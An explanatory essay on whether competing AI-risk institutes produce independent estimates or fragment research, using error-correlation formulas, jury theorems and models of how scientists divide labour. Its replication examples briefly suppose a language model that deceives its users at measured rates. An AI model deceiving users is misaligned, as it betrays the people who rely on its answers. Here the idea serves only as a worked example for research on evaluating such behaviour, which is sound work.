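# Whether Competing Research Institutes Improve or Fragment the Study of Catastrophic AI Risk

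## The institutes and the question

Since 2000, several dozen organisations have studied whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some are in universities, some are nonprofits funded by donations, some are teams inside AI companies, and a few belong to governments. They publish estimates, arguments, experiments and policy proposals on much the same problems, and no single body planned this. Having so many organisations may have made the research more reliable, or it may mostly have fragmented it.

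### What the risk is, and why estimates of it are hard to check

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. Authors define that scale differently. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two of its scholars, collects several thresholds for a "global catastrophic risk". One requires the death of roughly a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage, while another requires only serious harm to human well-being on a global scale.

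An existential risk is narrower and worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This includes extinction, as well as a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, even if people lived on for a long time afterwards. Two institutes can therefore publish estimates of 10% and 2% without disagreeing, if they have estimated different events.

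Ordinary forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. For example, Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), a foundation's account of a grant to a new research centre, reports that staff gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among their advisers. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to check. If one institute puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 10%, they give a safe century probabilities of 99% and 90%, so a safe century would shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.1. If a catastrophe kills everyone, no one will be left to compare the forecasts.

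There are subtler problems too. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the closing report on the Oxford institute where he worked, describes two that its researchers studied. One is observation selection. People can only look back on a history that left someone alive to look, so the record will tend to understate how often the worst disasters happen. The other is error in the analysis itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the risk analysis is sound. Then

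P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

and the analysis supplies only the first factor, P(X | A). Say that factor is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the second term comes to one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. A second team that goes through the work can bring P(not A) down, provided it would not make the same mistake.

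Estimates of AI risk usually run far higher than one in a billion, so this problem affects them less. But there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and much rests on judgement. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, report that a review of the methods for quantifying such risks found none that was perfect. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value, though it drew attention to the subject. Without outcomes to compare against, the nearest thing to a check on one researcher's estimate is often another researcher's estimate, so the number of institutes and the relations between them matter more here than they would in a field with quick experiments.

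### How the institutes grew

According to its own chronology, the oldest of the institutes began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment. It describes itself as the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and spent the next several years on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the field would succeed in time, and since 2023 it has put much of its effort into persuading the public and governments. It now calls for AI development to stop until someone solves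 the alignment problem.

Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. According to Sandberg, it filled a gap in university research because funders like topics with prestige, a track record and a disciplinary home, and the long-run prospects of humanity had none of these. FHI brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. For the first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to its work after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI reached about 40 staff before the pandemic. Its largest team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for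 the Governance of AI. By then, Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising, and FHI closed in April 2024.

The University of Cambridge announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 to study extinction-level dangers from biotechnology, AI and other human technologies. Its founders were Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They thought the subject lacked respectability. In a statement quoted by New Atlas, the team argued that if the risks were real, keeping them outside serious investigation for sociological reasons was "an additional danger". The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* proposes steering a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards the problem. The post *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential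 Risk* concedes that CSER was announced before it had a physical centre or long-term funding. FHI's administrator became CSER's founding executive director, and Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes" that approached similar questions differently.

The Future of Life Institute has mostly held meetings, funded research and campaigned. Its *Our history* dates its founding to May 2014. In January 2015 it brought together people who were building AI and specialists in economics, law and ethics at a conference in Puerto Rico. The two groups had seldom met to discuss this subject. That year it also started what it describes as the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. Its best-known act is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause on training systems larger than GPT-4.

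Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The planned research included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's values from their behaviour. The foundation hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make the study of AI risk easier to enter and establish it within mainstream machine learning.

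Much of the growth since then has happened outside universities. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives three reasons: training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, AI companies keep their best models closed, and peer review is too slow for people who expect human-level AI within a few years. Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic had the models and the computing power, but from about 2022 DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what their staff could publish.

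Technical nonprofits could do experimental work quickly and without a company's commercial interests. Redwood Research was founded in 2021, FAR.AI in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023. METR, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, separated from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. Other groups study the risk through forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, founded in 2022, asks both specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) about catastrophe. Earlier estimates had often been one author's best guess.

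Governments were the last to set up institutes. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 so that they could test models themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

### Three waves of ideas

A list of founding dates shows how many institutes there were but gives little indication of how many ways of thinking they contained. Beard and Torres, whose history runs to 2020, count three "waves".

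The first begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its values came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and from a form of utilitarianism that says a world with more happy lives is better. Its researchers studied hazards one at a time (an asteroid, an engineered pandemic, a machine with the wrong goal), traced how each could lead to catastrophe, and looked for a step at which it could be stopped.

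The second wave developed after 2009 alongside effective altruism, a movement that seeks the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism, the view that we should concentrate on the future because most people who will ever live may live then. Effective altruists ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglect. AI safety ranked high, though not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of disaster. Researchers typically used expert surveys, simple models and explicit personal probabilities. This wave also brought funding that supported FHI and MIRI and helped found CSER, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI.

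The third wave borrowed from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers study vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards, since a modest shock can cause a fragile society to collapse. Many of them reject the idea that the aim is to maximise future value. Researchers at CSER have done some of this work.

Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so they describe the first two after having moved on from them. They add that the waves are not schools or social groups, since many scholars worked in more than one and no wave replaced the last. Even so, they judged that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field, "maybe a significant majority". If that is right, the number of institutes grew faster than the range of outlooks. Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that a single "techno-utopian"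 approach dominates the field.

### What several institutes might produce

There are two opposing intuitions about this. The first is that rivals catch each other's errors. A researcher who has built a career on an argument is poorly placed to find its flaws, while someone at another institute, with different teachers and funders, has good reason to look for them. Transformer warns that when funders and researchers share buildings and friendships, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and research gathers in a few clusters. Having several institutes also helps work continue if one shuts down. When FHI closed, the governance team that had left three years earlier carried on.

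The second intuition is that rival institutes scatter scarce talent. Few people have been able to do this work for most of the field's history, and every new institute needs its own director, administrators and donors. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after the funder and the university had already approved it. Speed also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are "like three years in the rest of the world". If he is right, it seems wasteful for several half-staffed teams to build the same test, and sensible for a close-knit community to share results by text message.

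Plurality, the mere existence of several institutes working on the same questions, could have three results, and a field could show all of them at once. It could produce independent estimates, whose errors do not come from the same evidence, training, funding or conversation. It could produce duplicated effort, which is repeated work that neither checks a result nor adds a new one. It could also leave the institutes with shared blind spots, which are errors or omissions common to formally separate groups. Sandberg recounts a case from insurance, in which the reinsurance company Amlin came to FHI because competing insurers all relied on the same leading models of catastrophe risk, and those models were imperfect. A flaw in one model could affect all the insurers at once, however many there were.

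Fragmentation is a breakdown in the traffic between groups. They stop using or testing one another's results, and their disagreements go unresolved.

Duplication is easy to confuse with replication because both involve doing something twice. Suppose one institute reports that a language model deceives its users in 12% of trials. If a second institute, unaware of this, designs a similar test, gets 30% and publishes, it has duplicated the first study. Nobody compares the two results, so nobody learns whether the model, the wording or the scoring made the difference. The second institute would be replicating the study if it reran the first one's procedure on the same model and reported whether it got 12% again. Both may take the same amount of work, but only replication would let the first institute find out that it was wrong.

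The table sets out what each outcome should look like from outside.

| Outcome | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | Institutes use different data or methods; when a question resolves, they turn out wrong in different ways; criticism from one changes a conclusion at another | Estimates shift together after the same meeting or essay; a few sources lie behind all of them |
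| Duplicated effort | Several groups release near-identical tests, surveys or reviews and never compare them | Later work cites the earlier work and reports whether its result held |
| Shared blind spots | Outsiders or events expose an error that every institute had missed; insiders agree with one another far more than with equally informed outsiders | Groups with different training and funding reach the same result; insiders raise the main objections first |
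| Fragmentation | Groups cite mainly themselves; a dispute runs for years while neither side tries the test that could settle it | Opponents agree in advance what evidence would move them, and some of them then move |

The table deliberately omits simple agreement between institutes. If five institutes all put a risk at 5%, they may have reached the correct figure independently, or their staff may have read the same book. A spread from 1% to 50% is no easier to interpret, since it could come from healthy independence or from groups that have stopped listening to one another. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how each institute arrived at its estimate and what its researchers did when they saw the others.

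## How much several related estimates are worth

Suppose ten institutes each estimate the same risk, and we average the results. If their errors are unrelated, the estimates that are too high will tend to offset those that are too low, and the average should be much closer to the truth than a typical single estimate. But if all ten took a key assumption from the same book, a mistake in the book affects every estimate, and averaging won't remove it. In most real groups, the errors are partly related.

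### The effective number of estimates

Write institute i's error as

e_i = c + u_i

Here c is a common part, the same for everyone, such as the effect of a flawed dataset that they all used. The private part, u_i, belongs to one institute, such as a slip in its own spreadsheet. Assume for now that the private parts are unrelated to c and to one another, that neither part runs high or low on average, and that all the institutes are equally accurate. Let C be the variance (the average squared size) of the common part and U the variance of the private part. A single estimate then has error variance C + U. Two institutes' errors overlap only in c, so the correlation between them is

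ρ = C / (C + U)

This is the common part's share of the variance.

Averaging n estimates divides the private variance by n and leaves the common variance alone, so the average has error variance C + U/n. If σ² stands for C + U, this equals σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of m fully independent estimates of the same quality would have error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of estimates, the number of fully independent ones that the related set is worth:

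m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the number of independent estimates, m, that are worth as much as n equally precise estimates with a positive pairwise correlation ρ. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Institutes | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
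| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of any two institutes have a correlation of 0.5, estimates from ten institutes are worth about 1.8 independent estimates. Estimates from a hundred are worth 1.98, slightly less than estimates from two institutes with unrelated errors.

Correlations this high do occur. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, compared forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 with what then happened. Forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has about 40 participants, so by the formula they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first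 five. The three economists argue that errors are more correlated for growth because simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, while inflation is complicated enough that forecasters try a wider range of models.

Some institutes will be more closely related than others, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still describes the typical group of a given size if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. Ten institutes in two camps of five, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each camp and none between them, are worth 2.4 independent estimates, while ten in a single such camp are worth 1.2. Adding one institute with unrelated errors to nine that correlate at 0.8 raises the effective number from 1.2 to 2.2 if whoever combines the estimates gives the new one enough weight, but only to 1.5 if they weight all ten equally.

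The effective number can also mislead, because it compares a group with one of its own members and so can fall while the group gets more accurate. Suppose ten institutes have a shared error variance, C, of 1 and a private error variance, U, of 3. Their correlation is 0.25, their effective number is 3.1, and their average has an error variance of 1.3. If they then compare notes and fix many of their private errors, bringing U down to 1, the correlation rises to 0.5 and the effective number drops to 1.8, but the error variance of the average falls to 1.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the related point that discussion makes people's sources more alike but also gives each person more of them. Keeping institutes apart just to protect their independence could make all of them less accurate.

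### Why competent people make related errors

Experts' estimates can be correlated even if the experts never talk to one another. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), cite the usual reasons for correlation. Experts look at roughly the same data, have similar training and methods, and read and discuss one another's views. In one study they describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Two good judges may give similar estimates simply because both are close to the truth, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula above, which requires the correlation between errors.

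Broomell and Budescu also built a model in which each judge takes a weighted average of the available clues, plus some noise. The correlation between the clues strongly affects the correlation between the judges' estimates. Suppose two institutes both use theoretical arguments and laboratory experiments, but one gives theory twice the weight of experiment and the other does the reverse. If the two kinds of evidence have a correlation of 0.5 and neither institute adds any noise, their estimates have a correlation of 0.93, which makes the institutes nearly interchangeable as sources despite their different methods.

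### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging is suited to noisy measurements of one quantity. When institutes report evidence for or against a hypothesis, it can go badly wrong.

Suppose a minister gives a hypothesis a 10% probability, or odds of 1:9. She reads a report whose findings are four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply the odds by four, which gives 4:9, or 31%. A second institute then publishes a report of equal strength. If it rests on separate evidence, she should multiply by four again, which gives 16:9, or 64%. If both institutes analysed the same experiment in the same way, the second report adds no new evidence and she should stay at 31%.

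The error from double counting grows quickly. If the minister treated ten restatements of that one experiment as fresh evidence, her probability would rise from 10% to more than 99.99%. Averaging can cause the opposite error. Suppose both institutes also started from 10% and each now announces a probability of 31%. The average is 31%, which is much too low if their evidence is separate. The published probabilities are the same whether the evidence is shared or separate, so the minister has to find out what evidence each one is based on.

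Readers often don't adjust for estimates that share a source. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 online participants invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher (on a 100-point scale) in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. The 2-point gap between the first two groups was not statistically significant, and participants were good at recalling which experts they had seen.

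Readers might reasonably assume that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials, so Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays by students, who had no such expertise. The gap was 1 point. Noticing a shared source was not enough to make people discount it. The participants were members of the public reading about unfamiliar topics, so specialists may do better in their own field.

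### Votes and the jury theorem

The best-known argument for large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If members vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

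Secret ballots are not enough to make votes independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another may still have seen the same misleading witness or learned the same faulty method. One person's mistake then makes it more likely that the others are mistaken too.

Even weak dependence can remove the benefit of a large group. In a standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². If everyone is right 60% of the time and copies the leader 20% of the time, the correlation is only 0.04, so by the formula a huge group should be worth 25 independent members. But when the leader is wrong, only 48% of the votes are correct (60% of the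 80% who think for themselves), so the majority is wrong too. A very large group is therefore right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

A common shortcut does not capture this. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, treats a correlated group as an independent group of the effective size and applies a normal approximation. In the opinion-leader case, this would give about 85%. Under the assumptions above, the effective number is exact for the squared error of an average, but for majority votes, how the dependence arises also matters.

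Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, examine a different kind of dependence. Each juror interprets the shared evidence separately and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer. But even the ideal observer can be misled, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, and then a large jury will almost certainly be wrong too. If evidence of a certain kind misleads one time in five, even a very large jury relying on it cannot expect to be right more than about 80% of the time. In the published version, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that many expert panels are in this position.

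Analysts can correct one another's readings of an experiment, but they need a different experiment to find out that the first one was misleading.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

The error model also shows why agreement is such poor evidence of accuracy. Subtract one institute's estimate from another's. The true value drops out, and so does the common error:

e_i − e_j = u_i − u_j

The spread of the estimates therefore depends only on the private errors. However closely the estimates agree, the common error could be any size.

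Disagreement between institutes doesn't prove that their estimates are independent. In Dietrich and List's jury model, members who share the same evidence disagree because they interpret it differently. An institute that deliberately takes the opposite position from a rival also depends on that rival as much as an imitator does.

People who favour intellectual diversity often cite an identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, puts it this way:

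crowd's squared error = average squared error − diversity

The crowd's estimate is the plain average of its members' estimates, and diversity is the average squared distance of those estimates from the crowd's. Page applies these measures to Francis Galton's data on a crowd guessing the weight of a steer. The members' average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4. The crowd's squared error was the difference, 0.6.

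The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose three institutes estimate that a model deceives its users 5%, 10% and 15% of the time, and the true rate is 20%. In squared percentage points, the average error is 116.7 and the diversity is 16.7, so the crowd's error is 100. If the outer two estimates were 0% and 20% instead, diversity would rise to 66.7, but the average error would rise to 166.7 and the crowd's error would still be 100. Greater diversity reduces the crowd's error only if the average error rises by less than the diversity does. If the true rate had been 10%, the original three estimates would have had the same diversity, but the crowd's error would have been zero.

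### Who chooses to study the risk

So far the errors have had no tendency to run high or low. Page also gives a version for expected error that drops this assumption:

expected squared error = B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

B is the members' average bias, Var their average variance and Cov the average covariance between them. Adding members shrinks the middle term but does not change B².

Selection can create such a bias even if nobody copies anyone. People who already judge a risk to be high are more likely to join an institute that studies it, since few would spend a career on a danger they thought imaginary. Suppose the correct figure for some risk is 1%, and many equally informed people estimate it independently. Their estimates, expressed as odds, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the correct figure, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If institutes hire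 at random from the half with the higher estimates, their staff's estimates will centre on about 6%, or about 36% if they hire from the top tenth.

The recruits will also agree with one another more than people in the population do. In the top half, the spread of estimates on the logarithmic scale is about 60% of the population's, and in the top tenth it is about 41%. Selection can thus produce a group that is biased and unusually unanimous, even though each member made up their own mind. Opening another institute that hires the same way won't help.

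This example assumes that high estimates are mistakes. Perhaps the people who looked hardest at the evidence became worried and then changed careers, in which case the institutes selected for knowledge. Sceptics select themselves too, since someone who dismisses a risk early may never study it enough to discover that they were wrong. So a gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates doesn't show which group is biased. Researchers could learn more by recording people's estimates before they study the subject, paying them to study it regardless of those estimates, and then asking for their estimates again.

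### When nobody can measure the correlation

One objection is that ρ describes errors over many occasions, and a catastrophe would happen at most once. Diebold and colleagues had more than fifty years of quarterly forecasts, but estimates of an AI catastrophe have no such record. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, found that different assumptions about correlation can lead to contradictory conclusions about what new information is worth. Even with some data, correcting for dependence can make the combined estimate worse. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that estimating experts' skills and correlations introduces new errors, which may be why simple averages often do better.

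The objection is a good reason not to publish a "corrected" probability of catastrophe to two decimal places. But there are several rough substitutes for a measured ρ. The closest is the correlation between the same institutes' errors on shorter-term AI questions that have already resolved, though the assumptions that matter for next year's benchmarks may not matter for catastrophe. Another is how often an institute's figure follows someone else's. Under Karge's assumptions, copying one time in three implies a correlation of about 0.11, and copying seven times in ten implies 0.49. These figures leave out shared data and training, so the real correlation could be higher.

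People can also judge the correlation directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found in experiments that direct judgements of correlation varied less than figures derived by other methods, and that training and experience with the variables helped somewhat. Less variation doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially if the judges belong to the field whose independence is in doubt.

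For many purposes, a range for ρ is enough. If ρ is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, even an unlimited number of institutes is worth only between 1.25 and 3.3 independent estimates. Forty institutes would amount to forty separate checks only if ρ were almost exactly zero. At a correlation of 0.05, they are worth about 14.

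## Models of how research groups divide work and share results

Research institutes choose what to work on and whose results to read. Since 1990, philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of both choices. The models describe chemists and doctors, and only parts of them apply to AI risk. Still, they show how a research community can benefit from having several groups and how it can split into camps that never agree.

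### Why some groups should work on the weaker method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all wanted to know the structure of an important molecule. They could either photograph it with X-rays or guess at its structure and build models. They all used X-rays, because everyone agreed that this gave a lone chemist a better chance, and they still had not found the structure. Each chemist's choice was sensible, but together their choices left nobody trying the other method.

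This is a mistake because each extra group adds less to a method that already has plenty. Suppose ten groups can choose between methods A and B. If a of them choose A and b choose B, the methods succeed with probabilities p_A = 0.6(1 − 0.5^a) and p_B = 0.3(1 − 0.5^b). These probabilities can't exceed 0.6 and 0.3, and each added group halves the remaining distance to its method's limit. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B).

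| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.688 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.702 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.703 |

If all ten groups work on A, an eleventh would add about 0.0003. Moving one of the ten to B would add 0.06, about two hundred times as much.

The best split is close to even, although A is twice as promising. Kitcher derived a formula for this, using the simplifying assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. With N groups and ceilings p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on A is

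N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra groups. In the example k is ln 2, so the formula gives 5.5. Being twice as promising earns A only half a group more than an equal share.

The gain also depends on the methods failing for different reasons. Suppose A and B both rest on one assumption, which has a 60% chance of being true, and neither can work if it is false. If each method's own chance of success stays the same as before, the six-four split gives 0.595, slightly less than the 0.599 from putting every group on A. Moving four groups to B adds nothing because B, like A, fails if the assumption is false.

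Kitcher extended the argument to rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of two theories, adding up to 1. Under his simplest assumptions, a community should divide its researchers if

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

Here p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it, and u₂ is the value of settling the dispute that way. The value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start is u₁, and the value of having everyone work on the false one is −u₁. If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should split when the theories have a 55% and 45% chance of being true, but not when the chances are 80% and 20%.

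### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

A researcher who only wants to use the method that works will choose A whatever the others do, since a single group on A has a slightly better chance of success than ten groups on B. Kitcher therefore asked what would happen if the researchers were ruthless egoists who wanted a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, and that chance shrinks as more groups use the method.

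With all ten groups on method A, each has about a 6% chance of the prize. The first group to switch to method B would have a 15% chance, so one switches and others follow. They stop at seven on A and three on B, where each A group has an 8.5% chance and each B group 8.75%, because any group that switched would then lower its own chance. The community's chance of success is 0.702, close to the best possible. These figures assume a separate prize for each method. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss decides it when both methods work, the groups settle at eight on A and two on B, and the community's chance is 0.688. In both cases, selfish researchers do much better than the high-minded ones who all chose A.

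In science, under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and everyone else who was working towards it gets little. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes and argued that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first.

For catastrophic AI risk, that condition often fails. If one institute reports that a safety technique works, a second institute adds something valuable by testing it and getting the same answer. But the priority rule gives the second institute little reason to run the test. Competition for credit could therefore spread institutes across many approaches while leaving most of their results unchecked.

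The priority rule may not even spread researchers across methods. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines ways in which the rule can fall short. Kitcher had already found that it can fail when methods need a critical mass of researchers. Suppose 40 researchers all use method A, each method needs ten people to reach its maximum chance of success, and the first few people on a method achieve very little. On the S-shaped curve that Kitcher used for such cases, a researcher who left alone for method B would have a 0.8% chance of the prize, against 1.5% for staying, so nobody leaves. If five left together, each would have a 3% chance.

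His remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole team to the neglected approach. A new institute can do the same. FHI, for example, employed several people to work on a subject that would have been a poor career choice for a lone academic. This is probably the best argument in these models for founding institutes rather than funding more individuals, but it supports an institute that takes up a neglected approach, not another one working on method A.

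### When results travel too fast

Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the researchers in these models know where everyone else is working and how likely each project is to succeed. Zollman (2007) instead studied a community that has to learn which option is better as it goes along.

Imagine ten doctors with two treatments. Treatment A is old, and everyone knows that it works 50% of the time. Treatment B is new and works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. In fact it is the better one, at 50.1%. The model then runs as follows:

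1. Each doctor starts with a random probability that B is better.
2. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she currently thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and updates her probability by Bayes' rule.
4. The rounds continue until everyone has given up on B or everyone is almost sure that B is better.

Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better. If B is better but they all abandon it, they get no new evidence about it and never correct the mistake.

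In a complete network every doctor sees every result, while in a ring each sees only her own results and those of two neighbours. Suppose all ten doctors are using B, and bad luck gives them 4,900 successes in 10,000 treatments instead of the expected 5,010 or so. In the complete network, a doctor who started the round 60% confident in B drops to 40% and abandons it, as does every colleague who was no more confident. In the ring, a doctor who also started at 60% sees only 3,000 of those treatments. If they had the same success rate, she drops to 54% and keeps using B, so she keeps producing data that could correct the error.

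Zollman found that the ring settled on the better treatment more often, while the complete network settled sooner. According to Weisberg, when complete networks of ten agents reached the truth, they did so about five times faster. The ring provides transient diversity, which means that agents keep trying different approaches long enough to test them before they agree.

Stomach ulcers are the standard historical example. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused them, and a few reported success with antibiotics. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea and worked on stomach acid instead. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 with a different stain. He and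 Barry Marshall struggled to persuade the field, and Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and made himself ill. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The researchers acted reasonably, since Palmer's study was large and careful and the results against it were scattered. If fewer of them had read it, more might have kept investigating.

The same history can also support the opposite lesson. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In his case, the field needed more communication. A second team that repeated Palmer's study with the same stain would have made the same mistake, even if it had no contact with him. The error came to light only when researchers used a different method.

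### How a community can stay divided

A later version of the doctors' model gives agents starting beliefs of different strengths, measured as a number of imaginary past trials. Suppose an agent thinks a treatment works half the time and then sees 520 successes in 1,000 real trials. Her estimate rises to 52% if her starting belief counts as four imaginary trials, but only to 50.25% if it counts as 7,000.

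When seven agents start with very strong beliefs, the complete network, in which they all share results with each other, becomes more reliable than the ring. The agents are too stubborn for an unlucky run of results to move them all at once, but they see enough evidence to persuade them eventually. Equally stubborn agents on the ring see too little evidence, and many of these communities had still not agreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds.

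Either limited communication or stubbornness can protect a good idea from an early setback, but together they can keep a community permanently divided. A community can fragment this way even if no agent is hostile and each one updates correctly on what it sees. An institute meets both conditions if its founders start with a strong conviction and its staff mostly read one another's work.

Groups can also stay divided while talking regularly. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated 16 chemists with two theories of burning. On the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so what is left should weigh less, whereas on the oxygen theory it should weigh more. Eight chemists measured how much gas a burning material took up, for which both theories initially made the same prediction. The other eight measured the material's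 change in mass, which was a gain in the simulation.

All 16 agents exchanged their beliefs about what each theory predicted. When they didn't share which theory they favoured, those who measured gas came to favour phlogiston and those who measured mass came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. The agents averaged their support, so a confident but mistaken group could have spread its error in the same way. For AI risk, this suggests joint conferences don't rule out fragmentation. Two institutes could understand each other's arguments perfectly and still disagree, because each had seen different evidence and neither knew how much weight the other gave that evidence.

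### How often less communication helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the doctors' model over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 simulations for each, and found that the ring's advantage was fragile. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when treatment B worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when B worked 52.5% of the time or more. It also shrank as the community grew, and was largest when each round produced little data.

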